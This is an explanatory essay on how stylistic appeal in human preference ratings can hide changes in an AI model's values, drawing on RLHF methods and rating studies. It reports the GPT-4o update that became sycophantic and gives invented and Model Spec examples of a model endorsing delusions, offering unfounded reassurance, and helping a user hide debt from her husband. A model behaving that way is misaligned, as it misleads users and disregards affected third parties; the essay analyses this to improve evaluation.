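# How style hides value changes when people rate AI model outputs

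## How people rate model outputs, and what counts as style or as a value

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a user's prompt. Companies revise these models often. GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, went through five major updates within a year of its launch in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers ask people which answers they like, both to guide the training of a new version and to decide whether it improves on the old one.

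Raters usually give one verdict on a whole answer, including its length, layout, tone and advice. A new version of a model can therefore win approval for how it writes even though what it treats as important has also changed. This is called masking. The style difference keeps the value change from showing in the ratings, or keeps reviewers from noticing it.

### How developers collect judgments

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A version's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a current example, the HUMAINE benchmark. Participants choose their own topic and talk to two models side by side without knowing which is which. Every message goes to both models at once. In separate conversations, if one model gave a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the participant's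 next questions would differ too, and the final choice would partly reflect the conversations rather than the models themselves. Afterwards, participants compare the models on five dimensions and may declare a tie.

Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in early work on its model Claude, but reduced each rating to a win or loss for training. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer may not be a good one, since raters still pick a winner when both answers are wrong.

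Raters can also score a single answer, typically from 1 to 5. Developers sometimes turn these scores into pairs by matching the best-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Everyday products usually collect a cruder rating, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the answer. A user may click thumbs-down because the advice is bad or because the answer has too many bullet points, and the click alone doesn't show which.

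In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version of a model and others the old one, then compares their reactions. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Except when making side-by-side choices, each user sees only one version and can't compare it with the other.

Expert testing is the least formal method. Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff who know the company's guidelines spend a lot of time talking to the candidate model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". These testers can follow up a suspicion over many prompts, which a user clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is unlikely to do. But OpenAI says they rely on judgment and taste. Their impressions are also harder to weigh than a percentage.

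### Training a model and approving it

Preference data is a collection of human choices or ratings that developers use to train or rank models. The best-known way to train on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links people's pairwise choices to scores. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

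The reward model gives each answer a single number. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists the factors that affect it: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the interface. The number doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Developers also use human judgments to decide whether to release a model, by comparing the candidate with the current version. Depending on the company, the choices users make inside a product may feed training or serve only to evaluate models, and they can do both for the same update. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for a new GPT-4o, then counted favourable A/B results, which include those ratings, among its reasons to release it. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic, flattering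 and agreeing with users even at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. When a developer uses the same kind of reaction to train a model and to approve it, a bias in that reaction affects both steps.

### Style and substance

A style cue is a feature of an answer, such as length, layout or tone, that a writer can change while keeping the answer's claims, reasons and recommendations the same. Substance is what the answer claims, recommends, refuses, discloses or leaves out. A writer can test a feature by rewriting the answer without it. The feature is style unless removing it forces a change to a claim, reason or recommendation, in which case it is substance or at least carries some.

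Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is that show how the test works. They come from two training stages of one model family, Tülu 3. The model that had learned only from example answers wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After further training on preferences, with DPO, the model wrote a longer answer with five numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert calls the information similar, and most of the difference is style, since an editor could rewrite the second answer as four paragraphs. But some of the content also differs, as the second answer mentions recommendation systems and leaves out prosthetics, which the first mentions. A difference in length often mixes style and content in this way, because the extra sentences may be padding, which is style, or further facts, which are not.

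Lambert would probably object to a sharp line here, having argued that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and a real source of value to readers. That seems right about writing in general, and a list with headings can make instructions easier to follow. This is compatible with the test, which only has to identify the differences that don't change the advice.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) makes a similar but narrower distinction for Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models. Controlling for length and markdown, the markup behind headings, bold type and lists, changed the site's ranking of models. The correction didn't cover tone, so a warm or confident manner could still raise a model's score.

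### Confidence, agreement, caveats and refusals

Several features of model outputs are hard to classify as either style or a value. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, contains sample answers that help to classify them. The October 2025 edition marks some samples as acceptable and others as violations (OpenAI, 2025).

Confidence is partly a matter of wording. A writer can use short declarative sentences or cut throat-clearing without changing any claim. Changing a hedge is different, because hedges indicate how far the reader should rely on the answer. One sample question is how many species of megafauna died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" is acceptable, but exactly 127 is a violation. The exact figure sounds more confident, and it also implies a precision that the model lacks. In another sample, the poem could be identical in both answers,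 but the acceptable one adds that the user may want to check the syllable count. Stated certainty is therefore substance, and the rest of a confident manner is style. Some cases are still unclear, since a brisk answer may leave readers more certain than they should be even if no sentence in it overstates anything.

OpenAI draws its own line in a slightly different place. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adapt tone and style to hints in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to explicit instructions and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The October 2025 edition puts the rule on expressing uncertainty at the more flexible level, alongside tone. By the rewrite test that is an odd place for it, at least where a missing hedge changes what the user is told to believe. (OpenAI has since revised the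 document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

An answer can agree with users in tone, by speaking to them warmly, or by endorsement, by telling them that their view or action is right. The two are easy to confuse, especially because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In one sample, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The acceptable answer is friendly and curious. It mentions that minds can find patterns in coincidences and asks about times when the newscasters talked about something else. The violation is also friendly, but it tells the user that the idea makes perfect sense. An editor could make either answer less warm without changing its position. Reassurance can also go beyond tone and make an unsupported claim. When a user who cheated on a girlfriend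 wonders whether she will forgive them, the acceptable answer offers sympathy and admits that it cannot predict her response. The violation is kind too, but it expresses unfounded certainty that she will forgive a user who is truly sorry.

Refusals also have both substance and style. In one sample, a business instructs its customer-service model not to grant refunds and to decline in empathetic language. Whether the customer gets the refund is substance, and the empathy is style. A caveat such as "see a doctor if the dizziness is severe" is a recommendation, so removing it changes the substance, but repeating it three times is padding. Moral commentary is often a matter of substance too, though it can look like tone. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable response provides the plan, while the violating response opens with ethical questions for the user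 to answer. Even if the two matched in length, layout and warmth, the second would still imply that the request needs a justification.

### When a difference in substance is a change of values

A single pair of answers cannot show that a model's values have changed, because a model's wording, and sometimes its advice, varies from one attempt to the next. A value change is a shift, visible across many prompts, in what a model treats as important or how it weighs one consideration against another.

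Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put numbers on a version of this idea. They took 50 value-laden questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had a model answer each question five times. A second model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic; two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with 92% of its classifications. The average of these probabilities over all answers on a topic is the model's value on that topic, *v*. The drift for a given stance is then a subtraction:

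drift = *v*(after training) − *v*(before training)

Small training decisions can change this number considerably. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca instead, a set of synthetic instruction-following tasks, barely changed neutrality and raised the probability of support by 0.15. Both are general-purpose datasets, and a developer could easily choose between them without considering immigration.

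Later training on a standard preference dataset changed the model's stances less. The preferred and rejected answers in such data mostly took similar stances, so the choices between them held little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, which may understate them, since under one method support on climate change still rose by 0.27. They also built preference data in which the two answers differed in values, and training on it could reshape the model's stances.

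Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of one demographic group or another, mixed in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly gave more lopsided answers than the training data did, and letting them reason first reduced the effect. The results also depended on the training method and on the order in which two methods were applied, so a developer can change a model's values while working on something else.

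Both studies measure stances on public questions. Many requests to models are for advice on private matters, where values show in whose interests an answer takes into account.

### An invented example: the hidden debt

Suppose a user owes $14,000 on a credit card, has not told her husband, and asks for help keeping it from him. The old version of a model answers:

> I wouldn't hide this. The debt affects your husband's plans as well as yours, and he has a fair claim to know. I'd tell him the amount and bring a repayment plan. I can help you write one.

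The new version answers at greater length:

> I'm so sorry you're carrying this. It sounds exhausting, and we can sort it out.
>
> **Keep it out of sight**
> - Switch the card to paperless statements.
> - Send the bank's alerts to an email address only you use.
>
> **Pay it down steadily**
> - Set up a fixed monthly payment from your own account.
> - Put any bonus or tax refund towards the balance.
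>
> You can do this. Start with the statements today.

| Difference | Old version | New version | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four sentences | About twice as long | Mostly style |
| Layout | One plain paragraph | Headed lists | Style |
| Warmth | Little | Sympathy and encouragement | Style |
| Confident tone | Matter-of-fact | Brisk and assured | Style |
| Concealment | Advises against it | Explains how to do it | Value |
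| Husband's interests | Gives them as a reason | Leaves them out | Value |
| Disclosure | Recommends it | Leaves it out | Value |

The table has "mostly" for length because some of the extra words are repayment tips. Those are substance, but a model with either set of values could offer them. The sympathy counts as style because it concerns the user's distress. A sentence such as "you are right to keep this from him" would be endorsement and belong in the lower half of the table.

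In the rewrite test, each version's advice can be put in the other's style. The old advice could be given with the same sympathy, under the headings "What to tell him" and "What to bring", and the new advice would fit into two dry sentences about paperless statements and a private email address. For the difference to count as a value change, the new version must also give this kind of advice in other situations, such as when a seller wants to hide a fault in a car from the buyer, or a tenant wants to hide damage from a flatmate who will share the bill. We assume that it does in this invented case.

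## How a preference for style can hide a value change

A rater who compares the two hidden-debt answers reacts to the change in style and the change in values with a single choice. The Bradley-Terry model can show how the two reactions combine. In the form Lambert gives, every answer has a score *r*, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

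P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 0.4 gives about 60%.

Suppose now that each score is the sum of a part for style and a part for values. The formula becomes:

P(new version wins) = σ(*b*s·Δs + *b*v·Δv)

Δs is how much more the new version uses an appealing style, and Δv is how much more regard it shows for the value in question. The two *b*'s are the weights raters give these differences. For the hidden debt, let Δs be +1 and Δv be −1, with weights of 0.4 for style and 0.2 for values. These numbers are invented.

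| Invented case | Style term | Value term | Sum | New version wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and values both differ | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 55% |
| Style matched, values differ | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Values unchanged, style differs | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 60% |

The style-matched case corresponds to the question that *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) raises about chatbot rankings: what would people prefer if every answer had the same style?

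*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fits a formula of the same form to votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models. In place of a value term, the formula has one number for each model, which covers everything the measured style features leave out, including accuracy and knowledge as well as values. A gain in accuracy could therefore also hide a value change. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift with framing and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A single score per answer can't reproduce these patterns, so the formula is best read as an approximation.

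A value change can escape notice in the ratings by three routes: offset, dilution and confounding.

### Offset

Offset happens when the gain from style is larger than the loss on values. In the example, the new version loses about five points because raters mind that it ignores the husband. But it gains more than that from its style, so it wins 55% of comparisons and looks like an improvement.

The win rate also can't show how large the loss was. A style term of +0.2 with unchanged values (a value term of 0) gives a 55% win rate, and so does a style term of +1.2 with a value change that raters strongly dislike (a value term of −1.0).

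Collecting more ratings doesn't help with this. The random error in a win rate *p* based on *n* comparisons has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 0.5 for 10,000. But the estimate settles on 55%, when the developer wants to know about the 45% that style-matched answers would give. The typical error, measured against that 45%, is:

typical error = √(bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

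With a bias of 10 points, collecting 100 times as many comparisons reduces the typical error only from about 11.2 points to 10.0. Raters' tastes would cancel in the average if some liked headings and others disliked them equally, but a taste that most raters share still biases the result. A larger sample then makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

### Dilution

Most prompts have nothing to do with hidden debts. If a value change affects only a few of the prompts in a test, the results from the other prompts can hide it, even when the two versions write in the same style.

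The standard formula for the number of comparisons needed to tell a win rate from 50% is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

*d* is the gap between the new version's win rate and 50%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). If every prompt involves the changed value and the new version wins 45% of comparisons, *d* is 0.05 and the test needs about 784 comparisons.

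If only 5% of prompts touch the value, the overall gap shrinks to 5% of five points, or 0.25 points. If raters must pick a winner and choose at random between equally good answers, those choices add noise, and the test needs about 314,000 comparisons. If they can declare a tie, the unaffected prompts add no noise, and the test needs only about 15,700 comparisons (784 divided by 0.05). An interface without a tie option, such as the eight-point scale that Anthropic used, can therefore require twenty times as many comparisons to detect this kind of change.

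Both figures are large compared with public datasets. Zilinskas and colleagues had 137,293 decisive votes across 116 models. A developer who tested only the relevant prompts would again need about 784 comparisons, but would have to suspect the right value in advance to know which prompts those were.

Dilution and offset can also occur together. With the invented weights from the table, the new version wins on 60% of the prompts that don't touch the value and 55% of those that do. Its overall win rate is 59.6%, but would have been 59.9% if its values had stayed the same. Few people reviewing a release would question a win rate for being 0.3 points lower.

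### Confounding

An analyst who has measured both style and values in each answer could try to estimate separately how much weight raters give to style and to values. This works well if some answer pairs differ mainly in style and others mainly in values. If the two differences go together, for example because the new version is warmest in exactly those answers where it ignores other people's interests, the method works badly because few pairs can show which difference raters responded to.

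For a correlation *r* between the style and value differences, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *r*²)

At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.3. At 0.9, in either direction, it is about 5.3, so a value weight that would take 784 comparisons to detect takes about 4,100. At a perfect correlation no amount of data can separate the two. (The formula comes from linear regression and holds approximately here, when win rates are close to 50%.)

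If an analyst measures only style, the style estimate absorbs part of the effect of values. For example, the true weights might be 0.4 for style and 0.2 for values, with both differences on the same scale and a correlation of −0.9 between them, so that more style goes with less regard for others. A fit without a value term would then give a style weight of about 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. This is about half the true weight, and the analyst couldn't tell from the result that values also affected the ratings.

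The French votes show this problem, although only among style features. When headers and lists were each fitted alone, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning for headers and 16.8% for lists. When they were fitted together with bold type, emoji and code blocks, those figures fell to 9.1% and 6.6%. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that neither set of numbers shows a feature's own contribution. If researchers can't cleanly separate headers from lists with over 137,000 votes, they can hardly expect to separate warmth from endorsement when a training run changes both.

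### Why the style weight can be large

A preference for style can offset a value change only if raters give style a lot of weight. Four ideas from psychology help explain why they might, even when they want to judge substance.

The broadest is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for judgments about something that people can't observe directly. For example, a forecaster infers tomorrow's weather from visible cues, such as today's temperature and rainfall. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it correlates with the hidden quality, and its utilisation is how strongly it affects the person's judgment. The two can differ. In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four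 features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' test scores was 0.47, so the judgments were useful but far from accurate.

A person rating an AI answer can see its length and layout at once, but has to work to establish whether it is correct or whether it accounts for everyone affected. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied the lens model to PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI responses. Length had the largest weight of the twelve features they measured.

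The lens model also gives another reason why more raters may not help. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an equation from 1964 that splits a judge's accuracy into components. Its main part is a product:

accuracy ≈ match × predictability × consistency

Match is how well the judge's weights agree with the right ones, predictability is how well the cues can predict the hidden quality, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies the same weights. Averaging many raters improves consistency. If match were 0.5 and predictability 0.9, raising consistency from 0.6 to a perfect 1 would raise accuracy from 0.27 to 0.45. Raising accuracy further would require different weights or better cues.

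If raters rely on visible cues because they lack better evidence, the cues should matter less once raters know more. The French votes fit this, at least for bold type. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in conversations with one user message, and only 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so some other difference between the short and long conversations could explain this result.

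The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgments of particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian instructor. He was friendly and respectful towards students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same direction. To check that he hadn't just looked better in the warm interview, the researchers showed both films without sound to 34 more students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each.

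The students didn't notice the influence. Most of those asked said that liking or disliking the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. People's explanations can be even less accurate than this. Chen and colleagues cite research on choice blindness, in which people explained choices they had never made.

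The experiment is only a partial parallel to masking, because what the instructor told the interviewer about his teaching changed how students saw his surface features, while in masking surface features change how raters see the substance. An earlier study by David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is a closer parallel. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the effect was especially strong when the essay was poor.

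When there is a halo, telling raters to care more about values also increases the weight they put on style. Suppose an answer they like also seems more considerate, so they see a value difference of Δv + *h*·Δs, where *h* is the strength of the halo. The total weight on style is then *b*s + *h*·*b*v. With a direct liking for style of 0.3, a value weight of 0.2 and a halo of 0.5, this weight is 0.4, as in the example. If the developer tells raters to care twice as much about values, the value term doubles to −0.4, but the style term also rises to 0.5, and the new version still wins 52.5% of comparisons. If the style term were fixed at 0.4 with no halo, the same instruction would reduce the win rate to 50%.

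In attribute substitution, a person who has to assess one attribute instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily, normally without being aware of the switch (Kahneman's Nobel lecture, 2002). Kahneman and Frederick proposed it in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) as the common process behind many mental shortcuts.

In a strict test described in the lecture, psychologists gave graduate students a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., who was tidy, clever and rather dull. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one. The sketch fitted the less popular fields best, and the second group was told that it was based on unreliable tests, so they should have relied mainly on how many students each field has. Instead, the two groups' rankings were almost identical,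 with a correlation of 0.97. The second group had apparently judged resemblance instead of likelihood.

Similarly, a rater asked which advice is better may answer by which one feels more helpful. But Kahneman acknowledges that people may sometimes give the easier answer because that is how they understand the question. He thinks this is unlikely for probability, since educated people know that it differs from resemblance. It is much more plausible for "better", which is a vague word, and a rater who takes it to include pleasant presentation hasn't made a mistake. According to Kahneman, people who notice a substitution correct their answer or abandon it, so a reminder could work for them, but a rater who means to reward presentation would have nothing to correct.

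Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer for the idea that people judge a message to be better when it is easy to read, regardless of its substance. Headings and short bullet points could make a response seem better in this way. The French votes offer limited support for this. After the researchers accounted for length, formatting and other features, a French measure of reading ease had no detectable link with winning, while bold type was still associated with 11% higher odds of winning. However, such measures reflect the length of words and sentences, so they miss how layout helps a reader.

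### When style is a fair signal of quality

A large weight on style can be reasonable. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signposts on average improved how well people remembered and applied teaching material. Style may also correlate with other qualities. On Compar:IA, models that format more tend to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This may be because better models organise their answers better. But the ratings come from the same votes, so voters who like formatting would produce the same pattern, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data how much each explanation contributes.

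A cue is evidence of a quality if it appears more often with the quality than without it. It stops being reliable evidence when writers can produce it without the quality. In another invented example, 80% of good reports and 20% of weak ones are polished. A reader who starts with even odds can reasonably put the chance that a polished report is good at 80%. If a new tool lets everyone polish, so that 95% of both kinds are polished, the chance falls to 50%, but a reader who hasn't adjusted still puts it at 80%. Kahneman's lecture describes the same kind of error in vision. People judge the distance of mountains partly by how blurred they look, so they overestimate distances on foggy days.

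Language models have provided several tests of this in human writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. It builds on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative because able workers can send it more easily than others. Before language models were widely used, tailoring an application to the job by one standard deviation more improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became widely used, tailoring no longer predicted success, and the amount employers were willing to pay for it fell sharply.

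In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used later publication as a rough measure of a manuscript's quality. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among manuscripts written without detectable help from a language model, but with a worse chance among those written with it. The study is observational and relies on an imperfect detector of language-model use, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference.

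These employers and reviewers could learn from experience, and the employers at least seem to have done so. Other people may not adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from written messages, even though AI can now write such messages. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) uses a mathematical model of journal reviewing to show that when polished writing becomes easier to produce, a useful journal can become harmful even though its reviewers behave exactly as before.

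A language model can add headings and sympathy to bad advice as easily as to good advice, and a developer can train it to do so without improving anything else. Even when layout is evidence of a model's competence, it is poor evidence of its values. In the hidden-debt example, the headed list may suggest that the new version is good at organising a repayment plan, but it doesn't show whether the model has considered the husband.

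## Length and formatting

The hidden-debt example used invented weights for style and values. Chen and colleagues give estimates for length and layout based on real ratings. They reanalysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses by 21 models in late 2023.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Participants typically held six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. They designed seven to capture qualities, such as safety and helpfulness, whose importance participants had rated in an earlier survey. The survey didn't cover the other five, which include length, lists and headings, and refusal language.

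A simple correlation between length and ratings would be hard to interpret. Better models may also write more, or generous raters may ask questions that need long answers. To rule out explanations like these, the researchers used a regression that compares answers within a conversation:

rating = *c* + Σ *β*·*x* + *m* + *p* + error

The term *c* takes a different value for each conversation, so it accounts for everything the answers in that conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's generosity. The term *m* accounts for the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer, and *p* for the answer's position on the screen. Each *x* is how much an answer differs from the others in its conversation on one feature, in standard deviations. Its weight *β* is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature when the other features stay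 the same.

| Feature | What the researchers counted | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | List items, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "be careful" or "seek professional help" | +0.05 |
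| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

The best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so the figure for length is about a tenth of that gap. The figure for refusal language mixes style with substance, because the count includes both real refusals and disclaimers that an editor could delete without changing the answer.

In Chen and colleagues' regression, the model and the screen position alone explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven features based on the survey raises this to 22.6%. Adding instead the five features that the survey left out, which include length and layout, raises it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%. The five features therefore add three to four percentage points, and about three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

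Those three or four points may understate how much style matters when a developer compares two versions of a model. The term *m* absorbs each model's habits, including how much it usually writes. If a new version writes longer answers to everything, this regression would count part of its advantage from length as general popularity.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which should usually be closer in quality than answers from different models. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but the weight on length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. This suggests that part of the original weight reflects quality differences that the measured features missed.

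The weight on length also varied by topic and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects. Raters may have had a good reason, since longer answers have room for more points of view and raters perceived them as covering more. But a model's values are especially likely to show in these conversations, so length had more influence in some of the cases where a developer would most want to detect a value change.

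Nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so the regression can't show that length itself caused the higher ratings. The models are also from 2023 and had a cap on answer length. The median answer had 57 words, and about 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence. Raters who want more than 57 words may not want more than 500, so the weight on length could be quite different for current models.

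### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Before their conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and safety 80.5. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2, the lowest of the seven qualities Chen and colleagues analysed. These scores can be used to check whether people who say they care more about a quality give it more weight when they rate answers.

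People who gave a quality higher priority didn't reliably give more weight to the text measure for it, such as cautious phrases for safety. Averaged over the seven qualities, a higher priority went with only 0.09 points of extra weight, within the margin of error.

The problem seems to lie mostly in the text measures. After each conversation, participants also rated their favourite answer on each quality. The count of cautious phrases had almost no relationship with how safe they found the answer (−0.01, where 1 is a perfect match). This is unsurprising, as the list of phrases included "it is important to note", which can introduce any fact. The near-zero weight on caution in the table therefore doesn't show that raters were indifferent to safety.

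Chen and colleagues then tried a measure based on perception. They randomly split the participants into two halves and used one half's opinions to score each model on each quality. Stated priorities in the other half now predicted ratings. People who prioritized a quality more gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average extra weight of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities, for example pairing concern for safety with a model's score for creativity, the average fell to −0.06, so the result doesn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

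This is some reassurance that ratings contain information about what people care about. It was weakest for whether a model reflected the participant's own values, which is the quality closest to this subject. In a regression that included all the measures, the extra weight for that quality was 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.88 for safety. This may be because an average of other people's opinions is a poor guide to whether a model shares one person's values. The scores also describe whole models, so they can't show whether a rater would notice that one answer was unsafe or inconsiderate.

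The same perception ratings show how length can affect judgments of other qualities. Participants rated longer answers as more "factual and informative", and length predicted this rating better than any other feature. The density of numbers and names hardly predicted it. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate. The survey item also combines two qualities, and a longer answer with the same density of facts does contain more information, but a halo effect, in which length makes an answer seem more factual, would produce the same pattern.

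The survey had no question about length, but participants could mention it in written comments. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, so asking people directly about a style cue seems worthwhile. However, the researchers' text search found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants, compared with 24% for longer ones, and it missed many indirect requests of both kinds.

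Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on length varies from person to person. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both in units of each person's usual spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about nine in ten people reward length to some degree, so averaging over many raters won't cancel the preference out.

### Short answers against wrong ones

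To set style cues against known faults, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and edited the results by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

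The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and a combination of flute-playing and yoga called "Floga".

Wu and Aji paired every version with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. A version rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

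| Version | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated every 100-word answer with factual errors above the short correct answer. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. By the Elo formula, the 100-word answer with several major errors would beat the short correct one 58% of the time.

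Experts took errors more seriously. Major errors lowered their rating of an answer by 270 points, and halving its length lowered it by 133. But they still rated the long answer with several minor errors about the same as the short correct one.

Wu and Aji also conclude that judges favour answers with factual errors over answers with bad grammar, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the crowd, the gap between major factual errors and grammar mistakes is only 10 points, which implies a 51% win rate, and the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers to those with several factual errors.

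The crowd's ratings may partly reflect a lack of attention. They were all close together, and crowd workers agreed with experts on individual comparisons hardly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A crowd worker who skims both answers can see which is longer but may miss the flute-playing. The win rate is the same whether raters missed an error or noticed it and didn't mind, so the distinction matters little to a developer.

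To address this, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and computed an Elo rating for each. This considerably improved GPT-4's judgments, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd's. One likely reason is that asking about accuracy separately doesn't make raters check the facts. Without checking, they may still judge accuracy by how thorough an answer looks, as the PRISM participants may have done when they rated longer answers as more factual. Separate questions about values could fail in the same way if raters haven't worked out what an answer leaves out.

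### Lists, bold type, links and emojis

PRISM combines list items, headings and bold lines into a single count. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how often each formatting feature appeared in winning and losing answers, using about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. People tended to prefer answers with lists, bold type or exclamation marks, and answers that opened with an affirmative word such as "Sure". Winning answers were also about 20% longer, averaging 192 words against 160.

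As a judge, GPT-4 showed a preference for emojis and links, but people did not. The paper's abstract suggests that human evaluators share all these preferences, but its detailed findings don't support this for emojis and links. GPT-4's preferences for length, lists and bold type were also generally stronger than people's. A developer who tests for style effects with an automated judge could therefore overestimate how much human raters care about formatting.

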